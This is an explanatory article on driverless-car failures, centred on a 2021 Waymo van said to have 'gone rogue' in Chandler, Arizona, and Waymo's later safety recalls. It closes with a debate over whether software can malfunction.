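# Self-driving car failures and the idea of cars "going rogue"

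## What do people mean when they say a self-driving car has "gone rogue"?

In a self-driving car, hardware and software detect the road and traffic, choose a path, and steer and brake to follow it. Passengers in several American cities can now hail one with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the leading American operator. It had about 3,000 cars in February 2026 and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

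Journalists and passengers often say that a self-driving car has "gone rogue" when it does something dangerous or baffling. Thompson (2026) still used the phrase in November 2026, in *Self-Driving Car Firm Halts Rides After Vehicles Go Rogue*, to describe problems Waymo's cars had at freeway construction zones. The phrase can mean that nobody is controlling the car or that the car has intentions of its own. A 2021 ride in Arizona, which the passenger filmed from start to finish, helps show the difference.

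### The ride in Chandler

In early May 2021, Joel Johnson was riding in a driverless Waymo van in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and filming the trip for his YouTube channel, as he had filmed more than fifty others. The van came to a stop sign where it had to turn right onto a four-lane road, but workers had closed the right-hand lane with traffic cones. The van's display showed a planned path into the closed lane, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Goes Rogue, Blocking Traffic & Evading Capture*, but the van did not move. Johnson called Waymo's support line, and an employee told him that a roadside crew would come and that he should keep his seat belt on in case the van started moving.

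The van made the turn and stopped again, partly across a lane of traffic. Because it no longer counted as stranded, the request for a crew had lapsed, and the employee had to submit another. After four minutes the van reversed a little and blocked more of the road. CNN's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse* recounts that other drivers honked and crossed the double yellow line to get around it. Construction workers removed a cone from its path, but it stayed there for several more minutes. The employee was telling Johnson that help was on the way when the van drove off, and she asked, "Are we moving?"

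Further down the road, the van stopped among more cones. Johnson told the employee to hurry because the van was "going to escape", and as Waymo's driver approached on foot, it drove off again for a short distance. A signal then stopped the van and unlocked its doors. The driver got in and took Johnson to his destination. He arrived about twenty minutes late and received a refund.

Accounts differ on how often the van drove off just as its rescuers arrived. That timing made the ride look like an escape. CNN describes one such moment, near the end. The BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help* describes two. Templeton (2021), in *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation*, counted three sudden departures, two of them as the rescue driver was arriving. When a reader asked where in the video he had seen this driver, Templeton said he had relied on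 Johnson's remarks and on a rescue car passing in the opposite lane; the driver himself appears only at the final attempt.

Johnson titled his video "Waymo Self Driving Taxi Goes Rogue: Blocks Traffic, Evades Capture". Others repeated the joke with varying seriousness, and TNW's *Watch this Waymo driverless taxi freak out and cause a scene* (2021) described the taxi as deciding to evade capture. Johnson was a fan of Waymo, and told CNN that he had taken 146 trips and would keep riding.

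### What Waymo said had happened

In a statement that Johnson included in the video, Waymo said its software had detected an unusual situation in the work zone and requested help from a remote specialist, and that "the Fleet Response team provided incorrect guidance". Fleet Response was Waymo's name for the staff who advise its cars remotely. Waymo also told CNN that an employee's guidance on the van's trajectory had been "improper", but it did not disclose what the guidance was. Templeton guessed that staff might have told the software that the cones were not there or that the road had only one lane.

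Nobody outside the company has confirmed the explanation. It is plausible enough, since a company has little to gain from inventing a mistake by its own employees, although this one does shift some of the blame away from the software. The bigger problem is that bad advice might explain why the van had trouble choosing a lane, but not why it was free to drive away while a man was walking up to it.

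Templeton expected an occasional mistake with cones and an occasional wrong instruction. He did not expect Waymo to leave the van free to keep trying to continue its trip, and he saw that as the real failure. Until the final signal came, the software could set off again whenever it found a path that looked open, and each time it did, the rescue order was voided and had to start over. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies automated vehicles at the University of South Carolina, told CNN he was surprised that no one had sent a command to halt the van in place. On this reading, the "escape" happened because nobody had coordinated the software, which was still carrying out the trip, with the dispatchers, who were sending someone to end it.

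Waymo maintained that the van had operated safely until the crew arrived. Templeton disagreed, and his view is more convincing. The van was stopped across a live lane, which pushed other drivers into the oncoming lane or the construction zone and forced the rescue driver to walk out into traffic.

### What was doing the driving

The usual vocabulary for this comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of engineers. Its levels run from 0, no automation, to 5, full automation. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. The system handles either steering or speed at Level 1 and both at Level 2, but at both levels a human watches the road and remains the driver. According to SAE's chart for the public, printed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), "You are driving" whenever these features are on,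 even with your feet off the pedals. Someone who stops watching the road is negligent but is still the driver.

From Level 3 upwards the system does the whole driving task while it is on, and the standard's name for it is an automated driving system, or ADS. At Level 3 a person must still be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system has to bring the car to a safe stop without human help, but it works only under set conditions, and at Level 5 that limit falls away. Waymo classes its cars as Level 4. (The drafters would rather people stopped saying "self-driving" at all: it appears with "autonomous" and "robotic" under the heading of deprecated terms in ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the twin of the SAE document. Hardly anyone has listened.)

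Anyone reading a "rogue car" story should first find out the system's level of automation. If it was driver assistance, a human was driving, whatever the car did. In Chandler, no human was driving, and Waymo gave Johnson, the passenger, no way to take the wheel.

The "set conditions" of a Level 4 system are called its operational design domain. California's regulations define this as the domain in which a system "is designed to properly operate", including the geographic area, type of road, speed range, weather and time of day. The domain in Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain*, which California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved in November 2025, includes freeways and car parks, every speed limit, rain and fog, and day and night, but not widespread snow or ice on the road. In 2021 Waymo's public service covered only some eastern suburbs of Phoenix, but the row of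 cones did not take the van outside its domain. According to Waymo's statement about the incident, the van was driving through an extended work zone, and Templeton thought the layout hardly unusual. Cones remain a problem, and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reported a recall of more than 4,400 Waymo cars after nearly a dozen incidents in closed freeway lanes.

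In remote assistance, the part of the system that Waymo blamed, staff normally answer the software's questions rather than drive the car. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones. The software sends a request for someone to confirm which lane the cones are meant to close, which is almost exactly the Chandler problem. Staff can also mark a lane as closed, tell the software to use a particular lane, or propose a path, and the software can use or reject the advice. About 70 of these staff were on duty for the whole worldwide fleet at any moment in February 2026, and they do not watch particular cars. Practice varies between companies. Steakley (2026), in Tesla's letter to Senator Edward J. Markey, wrote that Tesla's remote staff may take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour.

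It is hard to know how much the cars depend on these people. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies how often remote staff step in, and none would say. The office also doubted the companies' assurance that a car will ignore dangerous advice, and cited a case from Austin, Texas. In January 2026, a Waymo there stopped for a school bus, and its software sent remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. This account comes from federal accident investigators, in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It makes the Chandler explanation, which depends on the company's word, easier to believe because it shows that a wrong answer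 from a human can lead one of these cars to make a mistake.

Engineers have traditionally built self-driving software as a chain of four stages. Sensing turns data from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a map of the objects around the car. Prediction estimates where the moving ones will go next. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control works the steering, brakes and motor to follow them. When such a system fails, engineers can at least try to work out which stage was at fault. Templeton thought the Chandler van had located every cone correctly, so sensing worked, and the van's movements give no reason to suspect control. The problem lay between those stages, in working out which lane the cones closed. He also presumed that the software was not using what it had detected minutes earlier, such as the cones at the junction or the lane other cars had been driving in, either of which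 would have shown a human which lane was closed. Newer systems combine some or all of the stages in a single learned model, which goes from sensor data to a path more or less directly. Such a system can fail in the same way on the road, but it is much harder to tell afterwards where the mistake happened.

### Four things "rogue" can mean

"Rogue" can describe elephants that leave the herd and attack people, traders who secretly gamble with a bank's money, and waves, which have no motives. People who call a car rogue may be drawing on any of these uses, and they use the word to make at least four separate claims about cars.

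In the mildest sense, the car is **out of control**, meaning that the people responsible for it are not determining what it does. A lorry whose brakes fail on a hill is out of control, though it has no intentions. This sense fits Chandler fairly well. Waymo's employee learned that the van was moving only after it had started, and the crew had to chase it once or twice, depending on the account. But the van stopped for good when the freezing signal reached it, and Waymo could have controlled it earlier.

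**Disobedient** is a stronger charge, because it requires an instruction that the car disobeyed. The only instruction on record before the final signal is the incorrect guidance, and Waymo never complained that the van had ignored it. Templeton's understanding was that the software relied very heavily on what staff had told it and ran into trouble when this conflicted with what its sensors detected. If he is right, the problem was closer to too much obedience. In any case, rejecting staff advice would not be disobedience, because Waymo built the software to be able to do so.

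A car might also be **acting on a purpose of its own**, pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. The van had a goal in a thin sense, since its software kept computing ways to reach a destination, but Johnson had chosen that destination. Each of its lurches down the road makes sense as another attempt to complete his trip. Only the timing of its moves, as rescuers approached, hints at a different aim, and that is weak evidence. The van also moved when no crew was nearby, as when it made the original turn, and neither Waymo nor Templeton suggested that an approaching rescuer influenced the software. Whether some other car could have a purpose of its own is a harder question, and one ride in Arizona cannot settle it.

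The last possible meaning is that the car is **hostile** and wants to harm or thwart people. Taken literally, "evades capture" implies this, but there is no evidence that the van was hostile. It was a hazard mostly because it stopped in the wrong places. Johnson, who came up with the title, defended the technology in a tweet quoted by the BBC and described the episode as "the occasional mistake".

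Chandler supports only the first of the four, with the reservation that the means of control existed. The other three give the word "rogue" its force.

*Incident 347* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the ride to 6 May 2021 and classifies cause and intent separately. The "entity" field, which records what the reports present as the main cause of the risk, is marked "AI". The "intent" field, which records whether they present the outcome as an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, is marked "Unintentional". The classification was machine-generated and the entry rests on three press and video reports, so it carries little weight as a finding about this van. "AI" also fits poorly with Waymo's admission that its own staff had sent bad guidance. Separating the two fields is still sensible, because it lets someone hold the software responsible for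 a blocked road without claiming that the software, or anybody else, was trying to block it.

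## What goes wrong when a driverless car fails?

Accounts of the Chandler van's failure rely on a passenger's video, a short company statement and a lot of guesswork. Later failures are better documented because American law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and to provide a remedy. This process is called a recall. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so its engineers can send out new software without owners having to take cars to a dealer, and several times they had finished doing so before the company filed the notice.

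Waymo writes these notices and NHTSA publishes them. They are the best public evidence of what happened inside the cars. But in all five notices that Waymo filed on barriers, poles, towed vehicles, flooding and freeway roadworks between February 2024 and June 2026, it left the space for the cause of the defect empty or marked it as not reported. The notices describe the circumstances, the change Waymo made afterwards and the car's response, but readers usually have to infer the software's role in that response.

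### Chains, gates and a utility pole

In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 cars because they could drive into chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 such collisions from December 2022 to December 2024, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA had opened an investigation in May 2024 and asked Waymo about seven of the collisions, and Waymo told the regulator about the other nine.

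A chain across a driveway is hard to detect because it is thin and sags, so a camera or laser scanner pointed at it picks up mostly open road. Waymo attributed the 16 collisions with barriers to either the way the software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". In some of them, then, the software had apparently registered something in the way and the car hit it anyway. Waymo did not say how many.

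Waymo says its engineers were already working on the problem when the investigation began. The company released a software update to address it on 7 November 2024, but the update did not reach every car until 26 December. The last collision happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and the notice does not establish whether that car already had the new software. Waymo says only that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting a barrier.

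A smaller case from the year before shows more clearly how the software works. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), this kind of collision required four conditions at once. The pole had to be within the boundaries of the road, with no hard edge on Waymo's map between it and the drivable surface. The perception software had to give the pole a low "damage score". The pole also had to be in the car's intended path, with nothing else nearby that the car would have steered around anyway.

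Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how bad it would be to hit an object. A car needs such an estimate, or it would brake for every carrier bag that blew across the road. So the software had detected the pole, and probably placed it correctly, but then gave it too low a score. The map should have made up for this mistake, but it fell short of Waymo's own specification, and the company afterwards added hard edges near poles to correct it. All 672 affected cars had the new software by 3 June and the corrected map by 6 June, sixteen days after the crash.

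Nobody was hurt in that alley or at any of the gates. The same type of error killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car hit her as she walked a bicycle across the road.

### A truck that did not follow its tow

Software can detect an object and classify it correctly but still wrongly predict where it will be in two seconds. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a middle lane meant for turning, towing a pickup truck that faced backwards. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane, where a Waymo came up from behind and hit it with its front left side. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured no one.

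In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo attributed the defect to the prediction of movement. The defect arose only when the wheels on the towed vehicle's rearmost axle were turned well to one side and the vehicle stayed at an angle to the truck pulling it, persistently failing to track behind it. When a pickup is towed backwards, the wheels that steer are at the back, so if they are left turned, they pull it sideways for the whole tow.

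Most vehicles travel roughly in the direction they point, and most towed vehicles swing back into line behind whatever is pulling them. This pickup did neither. Software that expected either behavior would have predicted that the lane just ahead of the Waymo would clear. This explanation is a guess, since Waymo did not disclose what its software had predicted, but it fits the fact that the car drove up behind a pickup in plain view and clipped it.

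Waymo began sending out new software nine days after the collisions, and all 444 affected cars had it by 12 January 2024. The company called such encounters "exceptionally rare". It filed the recall in February, after discussing the collisions with NHTSA on five days.

### Cones against traffic

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a freeway lane and into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers all 3,871 cars that could then drive on freeways without a human. Waymo said the software failed to recognise the construction zone, was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both.

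A car with the wrong priorities may detect every cone and still drive between them. Traditional planning software compares possible paths, adds up penalties for things like passing close to another car, braking hard or crossing a line of cones, and follows the path with the lowest total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying beside a merging lorry adds 10 points and slipping between two cones adds 6. The car will go between the cones. Better cameras would not change that, because the error is the 6-point penalty. An engineer chose that number or a training process produced it, and it is much too low for a lane with people working in it.

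Waymo has not published how its planner weighs one hazard against another, and it did not name the hazards its cars were avoiding in May. One passenger's account offers a hint. Elliot Slade and his fiancée rode home through a freeway construction zone that month while police chased the car. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that he remembered cars all over the place and lanes that "were kind of all merging". Crowding at a merge is the sort of hazard that could outweigh a row of cones. But Slade was frightened and was describing what he saw as a passenger, and the recall notice does not identify individual rides.

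The same recall also covers six entries into construction zones in Phoenix in April, which look like a simpler failure. The cars "did not recognize and drove past" signs saying that a freeway ramp was closed, then entered construction zones that the authorities had planned in advance. Waymo mentioned no competing hazard in its account of these events. The repair therefore had to deal with both cars that missed a sign and cars that may have detected a closure but given it too little weight.

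Waymo released the fix between 16 and 29 June. The updated software recognises freeway construction zones better, prioritises them over other freeway hazards, and slows the car whenever it detects that it might be in one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles in those zones.

### Water ahead

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane that might be too deep to drive through. The recall covered 3,791 cars.

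Slowing down is the right response to a large puddle, and most water on a road is no worse than that. The choice is harder when a lane is "potentially" impassable and the software cannot be sure how deep the water is. Stopping can be dangerous on a fast road, where the driver behind may not expect it. That could be why the software's failure to stop showed up only on faster roads, although Waymo did not give a reason. It was still the wrong choice, since a car that drives into deep water can lose control, and the danger of an unnecessary stop here was small by comparison.

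Waymo acted the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where they were likely to flood. In the terms of the SAE standard, it shrank the operational design domain. It did not change how the software responds to water. This is a sensible stopgap, but it depends on accurate forecasts and maps, so a burst water main on a dry afternoon could presumably still cause the original problem. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied the final remedy and required it to file an amended report.

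### An officer out of sight

Drivers are supposed to obey a police officer directing traffic, even if that means going against the traffic lights. On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed a recall over intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the recall came after a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, the two accounts suggest that the car stopped when the officer told it to and set off again once the officer was out of view.

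If that is right, the software interpreted the gesture correctly but lacked the rule that an instruction still holds after the person who gave it disappears behind a bus. Human drivers apply this rule without effort. The Chandler van may have had a related weakness, if Templeton was right about the cones it had already passed. Both problems involve remembering more than detecting. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed, and said that they would respond better to manual commands, but it has not explained how.

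A crash in Austin was similar in several ways. According to a federal crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Waymo came to an intersection in May 2026 where police were directing traffic. It stopped, waited for the cross traffic to clear, drove in and collided with a passenger car. The recorded speed was 8 mph, and nobody reported an injury. Nobody has publicly linked this crash to the recall, and the Waymo may have been waiting for a gap in the traffic rather than a signal from an officer, which would be a different mistake.

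Police improvise in other ways besides hand signals. In November a Waymo on a California freeway came up behind a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. The Waymo tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Mack Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that he had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one, but he slowed down because a police car swerving with its lights on was clearly a sign not to pass.

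Hogan argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules, and that the social part was always going to be the hard one for robotaxis. The evidence here mostly supports him. Engineers can, however, train a car for a traffic break or write a rule about it, because it is a known police manoeuvre with a recognisable pattern. The harder cases are improvisations, which engineers cannot list in full in advance. Hogan asks, for example, what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not an officer, or if the diversion leads onto a freeway that the car may not use.

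### Questions that nobody answers in time

When the software cannot settle such a question, it can send the question to Waymo's remote staff. In both the Chandler ride and the Austin school bus case, a person gave a wrong answer, and each mistake affected one car. When staff cannot answer enough questions, hundreds of cars can be affected.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out the traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at the dark junctions, which made the jams worse, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained afterwards that its software treats a dead signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires, but sometimes sends staff a request for confirmation. So many cars had sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited in the road for replies.

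Each part of this arrangement was reasonable on its own. Requesting confirmation at a dead traffic light is cautious, and a car that gets no answer should not proceed. The trouble came from many cars doing this at once. The remote staff on duty in February 2026 worked out at one for every 43 cars. If only one car in ten sent a request within the same few minutes, each staff member would have about four requests waiting. The ratio works on a normal day because cars send requests at different times and for different reasons, but in a power cut every car in the district needs the same confirmation at once.

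Stopping in the road is the standard fallback for a Level 4 system. One stopped car is a nuisance to the drivers behind it, but dozens stopped at neighbouring junctions can hold up a fire engine. Making each car more cautious doesn't solve this. It would help if cars sent fewer questions to remote staff, if there were more staff to answer them, or if a rule let cars deal with a known power cut without asking.

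Relying on staff has a further problem. Staff mostly respond to requests from the software, and nothing prompts a request when the software has failed to recognise a construction zone. This happened with the cars that passed the closure signs in Phoenix, whose software treated the closed lanes as an open road. The June changes included more remote assistance for cars that had already entered a freeway construction zone, but this helps only once the software detects the zone.

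### The same fault in every car

In an ordinary recall, such as one for door latches, the manufacturer may call back a hundred thousand cars to find the few thousand with a bad part. Every Waymo recall notice lists the share of recalled cars with the defect as 100 per cent, because the cars run the same software release and any fault in it affects them all.

A rare situation can cause repeated crashes when driverless cars share the same software. Waymo was probably right that few cars will ever meet a pickup dragging sideways behind a tow truck, but any Waymo in the area could have met the one in Phoenix, and two hit it within minutes. If a human driver had hit the pickup while looking at a phone, the next driver would very likely have steered around it, because the first driver's distraction would not have affected the second. The second Waymo had the same software as the first, and no information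 from the first collision reached it in time.

The freeway entries also came in clusters. Of the 13 in the notice for the first recall, five happened on one day in April and seven on one day in May. A weakness shared by all the cars would produce a string of entries on one night, which would be a strange coincidence among seven independent human drivers. Other Waymos may still have passed those places safely. The notice doesn't include a count of them, and small differences in the surrounding traffic can lead identical software to different paths.

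Shared software lets a company fix a fault across its whole fleet quickly, as companies point out. One crash into a pole in an alley led to a repair for 672 cars in just over two weeks. No road safety campaign has corrected human drivers that fast. But if the company doesn't find the fault, or the new release doesn't work, the whole fleet carries the fault for longer. The collisions with chains and gates went on for two years. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes another fault common to the affected fleet, which led to Waymo's December 2025 recall. Cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again before it had finished loading. Most of the later violations that investigators are looking into took place after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal.

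### Closed lanes, and a fix that did not hold

Waymo tried three times in 2026 to stop its cars from driving into closed freeway lanes. The spring dates come from NHTSA, and the autumn dates come from Rivers and Wilkins's account of the second recall notice, 26E086.

| Dates in 2026 | Entries listed | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve awareness of closures and the response to them |
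| 18 May | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software from 16 to 29 June and resumed freeway trips from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway trips nationwide |

In April, Waymo took what its notices call operational measures, changing where and how it runs the cars. These followed failures at closures that the authorities had planned in advance and marked with signs on the ramps. The Bay Area cars failed differently a month later, by leaving an open lane through a gap in the cones. Better knowledge of planned closures would not necessarily have kept them out, particularly if the software gave the cones lower priority than something else.

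Waymo made the more serious attempt at a repair in June. In the notice it first filed with NHTSA, on 17 June, it promised only software improvements and some additional protocols. The amended notice of 2 July lists better recognition, a higher priority for construction zones, and lower speed whenever the car may be in one. These changes address both faults Waymo had identified, and slowing down offers some protection even when the other two changes fail. Waymo had clearly worked out a good deal about what was going wrong, but it is less clear how it decided that the repair was sufficient. The notice includes no test results, and cars were back on freeways after five weeks.

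Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the notice, which Wilkins quotes. The word "exposure" suggests that Waymo wanted its cars to encounter fewer closures, rather than to handle them better. On 9 November, three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed for construction. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of these 11 incidents.

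The notices list 13 entries over about five and a half weeks in spring and 11 over a similar stretch in autumn, but these counts don't show that the June repair had no effect. Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the June notice refers to "other events" besides those it lists. No published figure shows how many freeway miles the cars drove in either period. If they drove several times as many in October as in April, the repair may have removed most of the problem and still left too much of it.

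The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, the only one in the fleet that could then drive on freeways without a human. The November recall covered 4,488 cars of the fifth and sixth generations, and Wilkins reports that both were involved in the entries. Some of the cars that failed in autumn may therefore have been new to freeways and had different hardware from the cars Waymo designed the June repair for. That would excuse Waymo only partly at best, since it decided when those cars were ready.

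It is also unclear from what is known of the second notice which fault remained. Wilkins, who links to the filing, quotes the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, with no mention of ranking one hazard above another. The June update may have fixed the ranking but not the recognition, or Waymo may have just chosen broader wording.

The nature of the problem probably matters more than the quality of any one update. The towed pickup was a single configuration, which Waymo's engineers could reproduce until the software predicted it correctly. Closed freeway lanes vary much more. One may have a sign on the ramp, another may have a line of cones with gaps wide enough for a car, and workers may move the signs and cones in the middle of the night. Engineers can test a repair against every closure that has already caused trouble and still not have covered the next one.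 Changing the ranking also has side effects. In the invented example above, raising the penalty for crossing cones from 6 to 12 would keep the car out of the roadworks but leave it beside the merging lorry, so engineers have to check that a change does not put the car in a different danger.

Waymo stopped its freeway trips nationwide in mid-November, shortly after California barred its cars from the state's freeways. When it filed the second recall, the company said it was still working on the remedy, and Rivers reported on 30 November that there was none yet. For now, Waymo is keeping its cars away from the roads where the closed-lane problem occurs, as it did with floods in April.

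## Is it a malfunction if the software did what it was written to do?

Most failures in Waymo's recall notices involved no broken part. The car that kept driving towards a flooded lane in April 2026 had working brakes, and its software had detected the water. Waymo also reported no broken part in the two cars that hit the towed pickup in Phoenix. As far as anyone outside Waymo can tell, the computers in these cars carried out their instructions correctly.

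A malfunction is normally a departure from how something is supposed to work. A snapped fan belt clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear what a program has departed from if it followed every instruction in it. Some philosophers have concluded that software cannot, strictly speaking, malfunction at all. If they are right, "the car malfunctioned" is as wrong as "the car misbehaved", and the failure belongs to whoever wrote the instructions.

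### The argument that software cannot break

This argument comes from Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), *On malfunctioning software*. They start with how people judge ordinary objects, and distinguish two ways an object can go wrong. An object dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or less well than one can fairly expect of its kind. For example, a starter motor with a few missing teeth usually starts the car, but fails when the gap lines up with the flywheel. An object misfunctions when it can do its job but also has a harmful effect that nobody intended. Their example is a film camera that took good pictures but overheated and could burn its user.

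Calling an object dysfunctional means comparing it with others. The starter motor is defective because other motors of the same model start the car more often. A cheap dart gun that often misses is working properly if it hits about as often as other cheap dart guns. If every pen of a certain model writes badly, Floridi and colleagues say the model is badly designed and that each pen works as well as a pen of that model can.

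Every copy of a program has the same instructions, so none can be less reliable than the others unless the hardware is at fault, as when a scratch on a disc corrupts a line of code. If dysfunction means being less reliable than others of the same kind, a copy of a program cannot dysfunction. Suppose someone means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but writes one that adds them. Given 3 and 4, it returns 7 instead of 12. The program and all its copies add reliably, and the mistake happened when the person wrote it.

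A single copy of a program cannot misfunction either, for much the same reason. In 2008, a patch for the online game EVE Online included a file with the same name as one the operating system needed to start, and several thousand computers then failed to start. Every copy of the patch had this effect, so there was no normal copy without it.

Floridi and colleagues accept that a program, meaning the design that all its copies share, can misfunction, but only in comparison with another program that does the same job without its side effect. They imagine a word processor that restarts whenever a user types in a left-to-right language, switches to a right-to-left one and indents the text. If a rival word processor handles this without restarting, the one that restarts misfunctions. If there is no rival, one can compare it with a possible program that meets the same requirements and doesn't restart.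 They think even this is only a loose sense of the word, since the problem can always be traced to a mistake in the design or the specification.

To count as a malfunction, the side effect must also be avoidable. Petrol cars pollute, and their engineers know it, but nobody says a car is malfunctioning because it emits exhaust fumes. An oven that scorches the kitchen floor is different, because other ovens cook just as well without damaging the floor.

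### Does it fit a driverless car?

Much of this fits a driverless fleet. When Waymo reported that 100 per cent of its recalled cars had the defect, it was in effect saying that no car in the fleet was worse than any other. On this account, neither of the two cars that hit the pickup in Phoenix malfunctioned, and the error was in the software release that all 444 cars shared.

The idea of a side effect is hard to apply to collisions. A camera that burns someone's hand can still take pictures, but avoiding collisions is part of driving, and SAE's definition of the driving task includes detecting objects and responding to them. A car that hits a pickup in plain view has failed at driving, which sounds like dysfunction, and Floridi and colleagues say software cannot dysfunction. They would answer that the whole release was badly designed. But they also remark that a camera model that never took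 a picture might count as dysfunctional when compared with cameras in general. It is hard to see why a release of driving software couldn't be compared with driving software in general in the same way.

Floridi and colleagues' formal test of avoidability is looser than the one they use when discussing pollution. There, they require an alternative that is about as useful and available without extraordinary effort, while their formal definition requires only that one could exist in principle. Software that never enters a closed freeway lane is certainly possible in principle, but it may not have been available to Waymo without extraordinary effort, since a repair in June did not hold. Under the stricter test, a weakness that every company's cars shared would not count as a malfunction, however many people it hurt.

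### Software that depends on people and maps

De Haas and Houkes (2025) reply in *Can't Software Malfunction?* that the argument rests on two assumptions. The first, which they call "complete control", is that engineers fully determine what a machine does by writing its software. The second, "self-containedness", is that software is a complete unit that needs nothing else to determine how the machine will behave.

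They reject the ideas that engineers have complete control over their software and that software is self-contained. Software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault in it reliably, and creating and running it involves a long series of steps by many people. As a result, the performance of a digital product can vary, often for the worse, even when no hardware has failed and nobody has made a design error.

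Complexity alone does little to weaken Floridi and colleagues' argument, because a design mistake that nobody could have found is still a design mistake. Complexity matters more to what we can expect of engineers. De Haas and Houkes note that if every failure were a design error, software engineers would have wider responsibilities than the makers of other products, which seems harsh if no method could have revealed the error.

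The assumption that software is self-contained is the better one to challenge, as driverless cars show. A Waymo's behavior on a given street depends on its software release, on a map that Waymo can correct separately from the software, and sometimes on an answer from remote staff. In Austin, a remote agent's wrong answer sent a car past a stopped school bus, although no hardware had failed. Software that lets a single wrong answer lead to this may have a design error, but calling it one on those grounds stretches the term to cover anything a better design would have withstood. The agent also made a mistake, and it wasn't a mistake in writing software.

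In Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), a short notice about the paper, de Haas and Houkes conclude that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, and who, if anyone, could have anticipated it. That is probably true of most of Waymo's recalls. Engineers still have to decide which kind of failure to look for, and they have made their own distinction between kinds.

### Two standards for two kinds of hazard

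Car engineers work with two standards from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. One of them, ISO 26262, dates from 2011 and deals with functional safety. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) says the standard covers hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour" of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Some of these hazards come from random hardware failures, such as a memory chip that stops working. Others come from systematic failures, such as ordinary software bugs, which result from how people designed or built the system and recur whenever the same conditions do. An engineer applying ISO 26262 would call the adding program faulty because it was supposed to multiply.

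ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe and that the danger lies in departing from it. That works well enough for power steering, but badly for a system that has to make sense of a street, which can do exactly what its designers intended and still drive into something. The second standard, ISO 21448, covers this problem. The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), applies to every level of automation from 1 to 5. It excludes the faults that belong under ISO 26262, as well as functions such as airbags, for which engineers already have trusted methods.

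ISO 21448 calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. The specification may be incomplete, so that the system cannot deal properly with an uncommon road sign nobody thought to include. Or the system may perform inadequately, as when emergency braking on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and stops or slows the car. The weakness stays hidden until a particular circumstance, the "triggering condition", exposes it, as the towed pickup in Phoenix did.

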